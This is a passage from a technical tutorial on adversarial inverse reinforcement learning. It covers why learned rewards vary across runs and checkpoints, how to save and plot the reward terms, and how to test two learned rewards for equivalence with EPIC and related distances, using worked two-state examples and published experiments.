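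Suppose each button in the two-state example leads to its own state only 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise to the other state. R is still worth 1 more than L under the true reward, but pressing "right" instead of "left" now raises the chance of reaching R by only 60 percentage points. Q is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 higher for "right", and the expert presses it with probability 0.632. The log-probabilities are −0.459 for "right" and −0.999 for "left".

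With a state-only g, a step from L to R gets the same score whichever button the agent pressed. That score can't equal both −0.459 and −0.999, so no state-only g and h can reach the end point. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument for any environment in which two actions with different advantages can lead from one state to the same next state.

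The resulting error can be large. Suppose the learner already copies this expert perfectly and the classifier trains until it minimises its loss. About 87 per cent of arrivals in R follow a press of "right", compared with 30 per cent of arrivals in L. The best scores are compromises, −0.527 for arriving in R and −0.838 for arriving in L. With these scores, h, and therefore g, is only about 0.35 higher in R than in L, when the true difference is 1. A learner that optimised this g would press "right" about 55 per cent of the time, so it would stop matching the expert.

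A state-action g can still reach the end point, but only if h(L) = h(R), because "right" can lead to either state and the score must be the same for both outcomes. That makes g equal to log π_E plus a constant. Randomness therefore prevents shaping from being exchanged between g and h, so all successful runs return the same g up to that constant. They recover the expert's advantage, however, rather than the true reward. If g also takes the next state as an input, shaping can be exchanged between g and h again.

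Fu and colleagues suggest reading f in a random environment as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. If g is the true reward and h is the true value function, the average of f over next states is the advantage. But AIRL's loss compares f with log π one sampled step at a time and doesn't require the averages to match. In the example, the compromise scores average −0.589 for "right", not −0.459. Kang adds that even if the averages matched, they would identify a state-only reward only if the transition probabilities varied enough between actions.

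*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces h(s') with its average under a learned model of the transitions. The score then depends only on the state and action, so it can equal log π_E if the model is accurate. The paper reports better performance than existing methods in stochastic locomotion tasks and competitive performance in deterministic ones. These results concern the policy rather than the reward. The reward term depends on the action, so shaping can again move between it and h, this time using the average of Φ over next states.

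### The random-MDP experiment

Fu and colleagues tested both forms of g in randomly generated MDPs where they knew the true reward. Each MDP had 16 states, 4 actions and a random transition matrix. The agent always started in state 1, and any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1. AIRL stored g and h as tables instead of neural networks, and the learner found its policy by soft value iteration, which solves the equations for V and Q by repeated substitution. These choices remove two common sources of error, a network that can't represent the answer and a learner that optimises poorly.

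The state-only g recovered the true reward, while the state-action g became what Fu and colleagues call a shaped advantage function. They shifted all the rewards to the same mean before plotting them. They then drew a new transition matrix and optimised each learned reward again. Both rewards came from the same kind of demonstrations, but the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward led to a policy only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

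Given the end point, we would expect the state-action result if each action can lead to many different states, because h must then be constant and g must be the logarithm of the policy. This reward encourages the agent to repeat the expert's choices, which are of little use once the actions have new effects.

The state-only result is harder to explain, because the recovery theorem assumes deterministic transitions. Recovery may have succeeded because 16 states with 4 actions each provide a lot of information. If the averages of f matched the advantages, they would give 48 equations for the 15 differences in h that matter, and with random matrices these would almost always determine h up to a constant. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the averages match, and in the 80 per cent example it shrinks the reward. The experiment is good evidence that a state-only g can work in a random environment,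 but it doesn't guarantee success in others.

### What to save and plot

A finished AIRL run contains several quantities that someone might reasonably call "the reward". They behave very differently at the end point.

| Quantity | Value at the end point | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, f − log π | Zero everywhere | Monitoring whether the learner matches the expert |
| Score, f | log π_E | Comparing the behaviour that two runs have learned |
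| Reward term, g | True reward plus a constant if the recovery theorem applies | Interpreting the expert or training a new policy |
| Shaping term, h | True value plus a constant if the recovery theorem applies | Explaining why two versions of g differ |

The training reward is the wrong quantity to plot as an estimate of the expert's reward, because it shrinks toward zero as training succeeds and would be zero everywhere after a perfect run. The user can compare the score f across two runs to check whether they learned the same behaviour, but needs to compare g to check whether they learned the same reward.

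It is best to save g and h separately, together with γ and the final policy, because f can be computed from them later, but f alone doesn't show how a run divided it between g and h. If two runs have the same f, their g networks differ by exactly the shaping that the difference between their h networks produces.

Before plotting g, it helps to subtract its mean, as Fu and colleagues did. A constant offset in g is harmless for training a new policy only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. Otherwise, a large positive offset can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, and a large negative one can encourage it to end the episode early. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that many implementations wrongly treat the reward after an episode ends as exactly zero, and recommends fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms.

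The open-source Python library imitation implements AIRL with two reward properties. If the user supplies a reward network with a shaping term, `reward_train` returns the whole network, f, while `reward_test` removes the shaping term and any other wrappers and returns g. If the user supplies a plain network with no shaping term, both properties return f. At the end point, the supposedly unshaped reward from `reward_test` is then the logarithm of the expert's policy.

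According to imitation's reference pages, the library's built-in shaped network, `BasicShapedRewardNet`, passes both the state and the action to g by default. A user who wants a state-only g has to set `use_action=False`. With the default setting and deterministic transitions, two runs can produce the same f but different versions of g.

The worked example in imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* departs from the theory. The library gives the learner f as its reward instead of f − log π and leaves any entropy bonus to the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the example sets the weight of that bonus to zero. According to the same page, the expert must be stochastic, but maximising f alone gives the learner no incentive to be stochastic. In the two-state example, if f were log π_E, this learner would press "right" every time instead of 71 per cent of the time, so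 it would move away from the end point.

The example also uses a discount factor of 0.95 for the learner, while the shaped network uses its default of 0.99, so the shaping terms no longer cancel along a path. Each step leaves an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.95)h(s') = 0.04h(s'), which can change the learner's behaviour if h varies widely between states. The same mismatch affects anyone who later trains a policy on g with γ = 0.95, because two versions of g that differ by shaping with 0.99 are not equivalent for that agent. Giving the network and the learner the same discount factor fixes this.

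According to imitation's *Reward Networks*, the classifier trains on the raw output of the method `forward`, while policies train on the processed output of `predict_processed`. Processing often standardises the reward by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. By default, the library updates both statistics at every call, so the same step can receive different processed rewards at different times even if the network hasn't changed. Setting `update_stats=False` turns off these updates.

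Standardising also changes the scale of the reward relative to the entropy bonus. In the original two-state example, the expert spends 71 per cent of its time in R, so the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.453. Dividing by it raises the difference in reward between the states from 1 to 2.21. A soft-optimal learner with λ = 1 would then press "right" with probability 0.88 instead of 0.711.

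The raw output of a shaped network is f, which includes the shaping term, because the library applies that term inside `forward`. To plot g, a user should take the network from `reward_test` and call `predict`, which returns its values without the standardisation. The user should do this for every run before comparing them, because a plot of g from one run would differ from a plot of f from another even if the two runs were identical.

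## Why the reward changes during training and between runs

The score f settles at log π_E only once the learner behaves exactly like the expert. Until then, f also depends on the learner, so two checkpoints from the same run can have different reward functions. Even after f stops changing, g can still differ between runs.

### The best classifier before convergence

As the previous section showed, a step's odds D/(1 − D) equal exp(f)/π(a|s), and for the best classifier they also equal ρ_E/ρ_π, the ratio of the step's shares of the two records. Therefore

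f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)).

A share is the visitation frequency of the state times the probability of the action there, so ρ_E(s,a) = ρ_E(s)π_E(a|s) and ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s)π(a|s). The learner's action probabilities cancel:

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) derives this formula and describes the second term as a correction for the mismatch between the two state distributions. The correction is positive in states that the learner visits less often than the expert and negative in states that it visits more often. It shrinks as the learner's state distribution approaches the expert's, but it can be large early in training. If the expert spends 10 per cent of its time in a state and the learner spends 0.1 per cent, the correction there is log 100, or about 4.6.

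The formula also limits what we can conclude from an unfinished run. Fu and colleagues justify AIRL by showing that the classifier's gradient matches the gradient of maximum-likelihood IRL when the learner is optimal for the current f. But Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients are the same only if the learner also matches the expert, so an early classifier update is not generally a step towards the most likely reward.

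### An early reward in the two-state example

In the two-state example, each button leads to its own state, so the long-run share of time in R equals the probability of pressing "right". The expert spends 71.1 per cent of its time in R and 28.9 per cent in L. Suppose the learner still presses each button half the time and so spends half its time in each state. The correction is log(0.711/0.5) = 0.352 in R and log(0.289/0.5) = −0.548 in L.

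| Step | log π_E | Correction | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, "left" | −1.241 | −0.548 | −1.789 |
| L, "right" | −0.341 | −0.548 | −0.889 |
| R, "left" | −1.241 | 0.352 | −0.889 |
| R, "right" | −0.341 | 0.352 | 0.011 |

When the learner reaches the expert's 0.711, both corrections are zero.

The correction depends only on the current state and is 0.9 higher in R than in L, so it is not potential shaping. A shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) changes with the next state unless Φ is the same in L and R, and then it is constant. The correction makes R more attractive than the expert finds it. The soft-optimal policy for this early f therefore presses "right" with probability 0.847 instead of the expert's 0.711, so an early reward need not have the expert's policy as its optimum.

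Even when g depends only on the state, it includes the correction, because the shaping term h can't represent it. As a result, g is 1.9 higher in R than in L, although the true difference is 1. The next table shows g during a run in which the classifier is the best possible and the learner fully optimises its reward in every round.

| Round | Learner's probability of "right" | Correction in L | Correction in R | g(R) − g(L) | Optimal probability of "right" under this g |
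|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.548 | 0.352 | 1.90 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.847 | 0.635 | −0.175 | 0.19 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.543 | −0.459 | 0.270 | 1.73 | 0.826 |
| Limit | 0.711 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.711 |

The learner overshoots, the correction changes sign, and the learner swings back. The swings, measured in log-odds, shrink by only 10 per cent a round. Saving g after rounds 1 and 2 would give two rewards that differ tenfold in how much better R is.

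Arenz and Neumann argue that, with a perfect classifier, any policy that does better under f also matches the expert more closely, however large the step. The step from 0.847 to 0.543 in the table is a counterexample, because it is optimal under f but takes the learner further from the expert's 0.711. The claim also fails for the discounted visitation frequencies that they use, since the same step still worsens the match if episodes start equally often in L and R. Their proof averages the divergence between two policies over the steps of an episode when it should sum the divergence. Smaller steps do help. If the learner in round 1 moved only halfway to its new optimum in log-odds, it would press "right" with probability 0.702, close to the expert's.

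With a finite set of actions, a user can measure the correction and remove it. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of exp(f) over the actions in a state equals ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s). In the first round, this sum is 0.578 in L and 1.422 in R. Subtracting its logarithm from f leaves log π_E, so checkpoints can be compared even when the learner was at a different stage in each. This method recovers the expert's behaviour, not its reward, and its accuracy depends on how closely the classifier approximates the optimal one.

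### Telling the sources of variation apart

Incomplete convergence is one of seven reasons why two learned rewards can differ. Each leaves a different sign.

| Source | Sign |
|---|---|
| Drift along directions where the loss is flat | Between checkpoints of one run, g and h change while f stays the same |
| Initialisation | Two finished runs have the same f but different g, and giving both the same starting weights removes most of the difference |
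| Unvisited states | Two versions of g agree where the expert and learner spend time and disagree elsewhere |
| Incomplete convergence | The sum of exp(f) over the actions in a state is far from 1, and the classifier beats chance on new records |
| Classifier overfitting | The classifier recognises the demonstrations it trained on much better than held-out ones |
| Finite demonstrations | Runs on the same demonstrations agree, but runs on different subsets disagree |
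| Different entropy weights | Learners settle on policies that are more or less random than the expert's, and the contrast in g changes with the weight |

Several causes of variation in the reward usually act at once, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Repeating a run with new starting weights and the same demonstrations tests the effect of the starting weights, while repeating it with the same starting weights and half the demonstrations tests the effect of having less data.

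### Flat directions and initialisation

Shaping terms can be moved between g and h without changing f, so the loss is flat along some directions. If g depends on both state and action and transitions are deterministic, there is one such direction for every state, and the initial values along these directions can remain until the end of training.

If g and h are tables and training uses plain gradient descent with the same step size for both, every update is at right angles to the flat directions, so training never moves along them. The final g and h are therefore the pair closest to the starting values among all pairs that produce the final f. This table shows two runs on the two-state example, both of which start with g at zero and end with f equal to log π_E.

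| Starting h(L), h(R) | Final h(L), h(R) | g: L, "left" | g: L, "right" | g: R, "left" | g: R, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.02, 0.33 | −1.24 | −0.66 | −0.89 | −0.31 |
| 0, 5 | 1.89, 3.32 | −1.05 | −1.44 | 0.38 | −0.01 |

Both runs fit the expert perfectly, but their learned rewards have a correlation of only 0.27, and neither is the true reward. Training longer would not make the two rewards converge.

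Practical training does move the parameters along the flat directions, which leave the classifier's output unchanged. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's update separately, so its updates are no longer at right angles to these directions. Weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero, including along the flat directions. In a neural network, many states share the same weights, so an update that corrects f in one state can also shift the split between g and h in others. The reward can therefore keep changing long after the policy and the loss have settled.

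A state-only g removes this source of variation, apart from a constant, when the conditions of the recovery theorem hold.

### States that training doesn't visit

The classifier learns only from recorded steps. Kang points out that g is unconstrained in any state where no step begins, and h is unconstrained in any state where no step ends. This can affect the state a user cares about most. If every episode stops when the agent reaches a goal, no recorded step begins at the goal, so the value of g there depends entirely on how the network extrapolates from neighbouring states, which may differ between seeds.

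Rarely visited states are nearly as bad. Arenz and Neumann note that the ratio of the two frequencies is hard to estimate in high-dimensional problems, especially where neither the expert nor the current policy goes. Plotting the difference between two versions of g next to the visitation frequencies therefore makes sense, because it shows whether a large disagreement lies in a region that both agents avoid and the data never covered.

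### Forgetting

The set of visited states also changes during a run. Fu and colleagues note that IRL methods commonly learn rewards that explain behaviour only near the current policy, because the reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier one. Suppose an untrained learner enters a corner of the environment that the expert never visits. The classifier lowers f there, and the learner stops going. The corner then drops out of the training data, so nothing keeps f low there while the network adjusts to other states. This doesn't affect the current learner, but a new learner starting from scratch will enter the corner again and may find a high reward there. Fu and colleagues did find rewards from the end of training difficult to optimise from scratch.

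The remedy in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is to train the classifier on the learner's steps from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. The paper claims only that this mitigates the effect "somewhat". A long run has many more than 20 iterations, so the learner's early steps still drop out of the classifier's training data.

Mixing in old steps also changes what f means. If the classifier still uses the current policy's probability π(a|s), the best f becomes

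f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_mix(s)) + log(π(a|s)/π_mix(a|s)),

where ρ_mix and π_mix describe the mixture of old and new behaviour. Both extra terms vanish if the learner has matched the expert throughout the window. If the learner has only just arrived, they don't, so it is worth continuing for at least another 20 iterations before saving the reward.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same remedy in adversarial training of language models. It lists classifier forgetting and "mode cycling" (the learner keeps moving between different kinds of output) as common failures, and trains the classifier on a mixture of recent and older samples to reduce both.

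### Overfitting and underfitting

The formula for f assumes that the classifier is fitted to the true frequencies. In practice, it is trained on a limited number of demonstrations, and in a continuous state space the learner almost never visits exactly the same states as the expert. A flexible network can then separate the expert's record from the learner's by memorising the expert's, even if the two behave identically. Its f rises at the memorised points and falls between them, in a pattern that depends on the random seed.

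*Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) changes AIRL in two ways to limit this. The learner makes several policy updates for every classifier update, which gives the classifier more varied behaviour to train on. After training, the user takes the reward from an earlier iteration, since the final one may have overfitted. The paper also standardises the reward during training, because ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward and is sensitive to the reward's scale.

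*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, recommends the opposite ratio, with several classifier updates for every policy update, because a classifier that lags behind the learner gives a noisy reward that the learner can exploit. The paper also keeps old samples and clips extreme rewards. The two recommendations address different failures, and held-out demonstrations can show which one a run has. If the classifier does well on its training data but badly on held-out data, it needs fewer updates or more varied samples. If it does badly on both while the learner still behaves visibly unlike the expert, it needs more updates.

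### Finite demonstrations

Even a perfect classifier can only match the demonstrations, which are a sample of the expert's behaviour. In the two-state example, 100 recorded presses in one state give an estimate of the log-odds of "right" with a standard error of 0.22. The true value is 0.9, so about a third of such samples would give an estimate below 0.68 or above 1.12. With 10,000 presses, the standard error falls to 0.022. All runs on the same demonstrations share the same sampling error, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that the reward is accurate.

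In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) analyse how this error affects the reward. They first estimate the expert's policy from the demonstrations, then use least squares to choose one reward from all those that fit it. They bound the error in the reward in terms of the error in the policy, and the bounds hold even when the data are consecutive steps of one long record rather than independent samples. Choosing the reward by a fixed rule also makes repeated analyses comparable, since the split no longer depends on the starting weights. They acknowledge that the rule selects one of the rewards that fit and doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity.

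### Entropy weights

AIRL's training reward includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, but users often set a different weight. Fu and colleagues used 0.1 for the simulated ant, swimmer and half-cheetah, and 1.0 for a point moving through a maze.

A mismatch between the learner and the expert can leave a permanent correction in f. Suppose the expert in the two-state example has λ = 1, but the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus of weight 0.1. With such a small bonus, the learner responds too strongly to differences in reward. If g were the true reward, the learner would press "right" almost every time and visit R too often, and the classifier would then lower f in R. Training reaches a balance when the learner presses "right" with probability 0.847 and g is only 0.19 higher in R. With a weight of 2, the balance is at probability 0.643, and the difference in g is 1.31.

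Without an entropy bonus, the learner keeps randomising only if both buttons are equally rewarding. At equilibrium, g is therefore equal in both states, and the learner presses "right" 87 per cent of the time. The reward then contains no information about the expert's preference, although the learner still favours R.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) blame the entropy bonus itself. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that if AIRL trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes an entropy bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy's entropy in the next state. They recommend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they treat as having no bonus. But the extra term arises because their theorem assumes that the expert ignores entropy while the learner is rewarded for it. If the expert is soft-optimal, a learner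 without the bonus has the wrong objective. A user should choose the weight of the bonus to suit the expert and keep it the same in all runs they intend to compare.

### Recent attempts to stabilise training

Adversarial training may also fail, and Kang lists three ways. The alternating updates may never converge, the learner may collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour, or training may settle at a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues saw very different returns across ten seeds when they trained AIRL's policy with TD3, which uses deterministic policies. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, because such a policy explores little and its behaviour at first barely overlaps with the expert's.

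*Hybrid-AIRL* adds direct imitation of the expert to the policy's loss. Since the policy could then copy the expert so quickly that the classifier learns little, the method also adds gradually shrinking noise to the actions. On five standard control tasks and two-player limit hold'em poker, it converged faster than AIRL and varied less over ten seeds. In poker, an agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a standard opponent, while one trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths. These results measure behaviour, and according to the paper, the method doesn't recover disentangled rewards. Where the true reward is known, Hybrid-AIRL can also fit its reward network to it directly, but this isn't possible with only demonstrations.

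*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) drops the adversarial game, arguing that the game's instability and sensitivity to settings hinder reliable reward recovery. Its method limits how far the reward can move in each update. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps the game but searches for a better way to convert the classifier's output into a training reward. AIRL's conversion encourages steps that the expert takes more often than the learner and equally penalises steps that the learner takes more often, whereas GAIL's only encourages the first kind.

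Stable training can bring runs closer to the same f, but it can't by itself make them return the same g.

### Do late checkpoints work equally well?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of checkpoint matters in practice and found that all the checkpoints they tested transferred well. They trained AIRL with PPO in simulated mazes and on the simulated ant. For each task, they saved the final reward and five others from random moments late in training. The maze checkpoints came from between 4 and 5 million steps, and the ant checkpoints from between 9 and 10 million, because the ant's reward was still developing at 4 million. The researchers then used SAC to train new policies on each reward, with five seeds each, in changed environments that included different walls and an ant with disabled or lengthened legs.

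This suggests that a good reward need not be a lucky moment in an unstable run, and that the late overfitting described in *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* is not inevitable. However, the checkpoints cover only the last fifth of training in the maze and the last tenth for the ant, when the correction for visitation frequencies should already be small. The five seeds were for retraining, so the test compares different points in training rather than independent AIRL runs. It also measured the new policies' returns rather than the shapes of the rewards, so six quite different rewards could all have passed. Checking whether they differed would require a direct comparison, for example by EPIC distance.

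## Checking whether two learned rewards are equivalent

For an agent that maximises expected reward, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. For a soft-optimal agent with a fixed λ, the scale must match as well. Two trained networks will almost never meet these conditions exactly, so the user has to find out how large the remaining difference is and whether it affects behaviour. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

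1. Compare the policies that the two runs learned.
2. Remove constants, scale and shaping from both rewards.
3. Measure the difference that remains.
4. Train a new policy from scratch on each reward.

### Comparing the policies

It helps to compare action probabilities as well as total reward, because two policies can earn similar totals in different ways. If the probabilities clearly differ in states that both runs visited often, either the rewards differ or at least one run has not converged.

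In a small MDP with known transitions, this comparison can show whether the two rewards are equivalent. The user computes the soft-optimal policy for each g, with the same λ and γ. If the two policies agree in every state, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that the rewards differ only by shaping. In larger problems, the user usually has only the policies that AIRL trained, and these may not be optimal for the final g.

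Strictly optimal policies provide even less information about the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A becomes unreachable, an agent optimizing the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

### Why plots and raw correlations mislead

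In the original two-state example, the true reward and the v = 0 reward have a correlation of 0, although both lead to the same policy.

Plots can also make different rewards look interchangeable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* compares two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, "Path" and "Cliff", that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under "Cliff" moves to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid falling into a square with a penalty of 4. Two other rewards on the same grid look quite different when plotted but are equivalent.

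The ordinary (L2) distance between two rewards is also a poor test of whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive number moves it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward whose values are all near zero is very close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

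Some researchers plot each episode's total reward under one reward function against its total under the other. This works if all episodes start in the same state and are long enough, because shaping then adds the same constant to every total. If the starting state varies, the added amount varies too, and equivalent rewards can appear different. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* used episode totals to compare two equivalent rewards in a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin, and found a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

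### Removing shaping with EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which the same paper introduced, first converts each reward to a canonical form that is the same for all rewards that differ by shaping:

C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γ r(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γ r(S,A,S')]

E is the average over independently drawn random states S and S' and actions A. Shaping by Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every step that begins in s, and therefore also from the average r(s,A,S'), so subtracting this average cancels the change. The average r(s',A,S') cancels γΦ(s') in the same way. The last term removes any constant.

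Suppose that S, S' and A are equally likely to take each of their values in the two-state example. Under the true reward, the average is 0 for steps that begin in L, 1 for steps that begin in R and 0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from L to R is therefore

0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The v = 0 reward has the same average, −0.791, in both states, so the same step gives

−0.341 + 0.9 × (−0.791) + 0.791 − 0.9 × (−0.791) = 0.45.

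| Step | True reward | v = 0 reward | Canonical true reward | Canonical v = 0 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, "left", to L | 0 | −1.241 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| L, "right", to R | 0 | −0.341 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R, "left", to L | 1 | −1.241 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| R, "right", to R | 1 | −0.341 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

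D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Here the distance is about 0.71 between the raw rewards and 0 between the canonical rewards.

For two state-only rewards, the terms in s cancel, leaving γ times the difference between g(s') and its average. The EPIC distance then depends only on the Pearson correlation between the two versions of g over the next states in the sample.

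Correlation ignores scale, so the distance between the true reward and twice that reward is 0, even though a soft-optimal agent behaves differently under the two. The ratio of the two canonical rewards' standard deviations is therefore worth reporting alongside the distance. If both rewards are meant for the same λ, this ratio should be close to 1.

With a large state space, the user estimates the averages from samples, which takes many evaluations of the reward network but no policy training. In the task on a line, a quick version with 4,096 samples for each step made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards with three seeds would have taken over four hours.

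*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also proves an upper limit on regret, the return lost by using the optimal policy for one reward when the other is the true one:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖ D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as D goes to zero, but it is loose. If the reward has the same magnitude everywhere, no two policies' returns can differ by more than 2‖r‖/(1 − γ), so even with K = 1 the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125.

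### The PointMaze experiment

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested the distance in PointMaze, a simulated task where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. It compared rewards learned in four ways: regression on the true reward values, preferences between short stretches of behaviour, AIRL with a state-only g, and AIRL with a state-action g. AIRL received 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. Regression and preference learning had an advantage because their training labels came directly from the true reward.

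They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one over three coverage distributions: transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that occasionally switched between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the distances and the average return under the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

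| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of AIRL's own learner | Return of new policy, original maze | Return of new policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
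| State-action AIRL | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL learners did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on their rewards failed, even in the original maze. In that maze, the new policies' regret relative to the policy trained on the true reward was 22.1 for the state-only reward and 25.5 for the state-action reward, compared with 0.3 for regression and 0.4 for preference learning. With the wall moved, the AIRL regrets were 16.1 and 22.4. The paper suggests that the AIRL rewards were reasonable for the transitions their own learners made but not for the different transitions a new policy makes during training.

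The EPIC distances correctly indicate that both AIRL runs failed, although a user who looked only at the two policies would have concluded that both had succeeded. However, the distances don't give a threshold for an acceptable reward, because none of these rewards had a distance between 0.100 and 0.404. The state-only reward was also much closer to the true reward than the state-action reward was, yet new policies trained on either one did badly.

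The researchers repeated the comparison for checkpoints saved during reward training. The distance measured over the mixture closely tracked the regret of policies trained on the same checkpoint. Regression and preference learning quickly reached low distance and low regret, while both AIRL rewards improved more slowly and less steadily. A user with access to the true reward could therefore use EPIC to pick a checkpoint without training a policy on each one. Each checkpoint came from a single seed, so the curves don't show how much of the unsteadiness would recur in another run.

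Without the true reward, the user can still measure the distance between rewards learned in different runs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests grouping learned rewards by distance and argues that a larger group is more likely to be correct if its members come from different methods or data. AIRL runs that use different seeds but the same demonstrations don't meet this condition.

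### Choosing the transitions to compare

EPIC can only detect differences on the transitions it samples. The PointMaze study included a hand-made reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 over the random policy's transitions and 0.00005 over the expert's, because neither policy often visits that spot. Over the mixture, the distance was 0.397. New policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward.

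A sample that is too narrow can also reverse a ranking. On transitions from only a tiny square that excluded the goal, the state-action AIRL reward was closer to the true reward (distance 0.558) than the regression reward was (0.705). For two AIRL runs, a sensible sample would combine the demonstrations, both learners' records from early and late in training, and some random behaviour. If the distance changes a lot when the user leaves out one of these sources, the rewards differ in the region that source covers.

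When the sample is broad, many of the state pairs in EPIC's averages are impossible transitions, because EPIC pairs states at random. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. A network that takes the next state as an input was not trained on such steps, so its output for them is arbitrary.

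The researchers demonstrated the effect with a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, this reward trained good policies, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642. A network trained by regression also produced good policies, and its distance was 0.690. They chose that network's inputs to make it vulnerable to impossible transitions, so the size of the error is not typical.

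Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γ r(s',A,S'') − r(s,A,S') − γ r(S',A,S'')]

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. DARD reduced the noisy reward's distance to 0 and the regression network's to 0.028. In a robot-arm task, EPIC gave a slightly smaller distance for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned by regression (0.182), though policies trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 were close despite the large gap in performance.

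DARD needs an accurate transition model, and it works poorly if all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found the second problem in PointMaze, where each step is short and the reward changes smoothly, so small errors in the network can hide the real differences. The last term of the formula can still include impossible transitions, since S' follows s while S'' follows s'.

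When a user has only a table of recorded transitions and rewards, rather than a network to evaluate, the averages leave out any transition that wasn't recorded. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, though an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD are both sensitive to the missing transitions. The paper proposes a distance called SRRD, whose canonical form includes further averages to reduce this sensitivity.

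### Shaping hidden in the action

Many AIRL reward networks do not take the next state as an input, which avoids the problem of evaluating them on physically impossible transitions. But a reward g(s, a) can still contain shaping, because the state and action determine the next state in the training environment. When EPIC samples a different next state, the output of g doesn't change, so EPIC's averages may fail to cancel the shaping.

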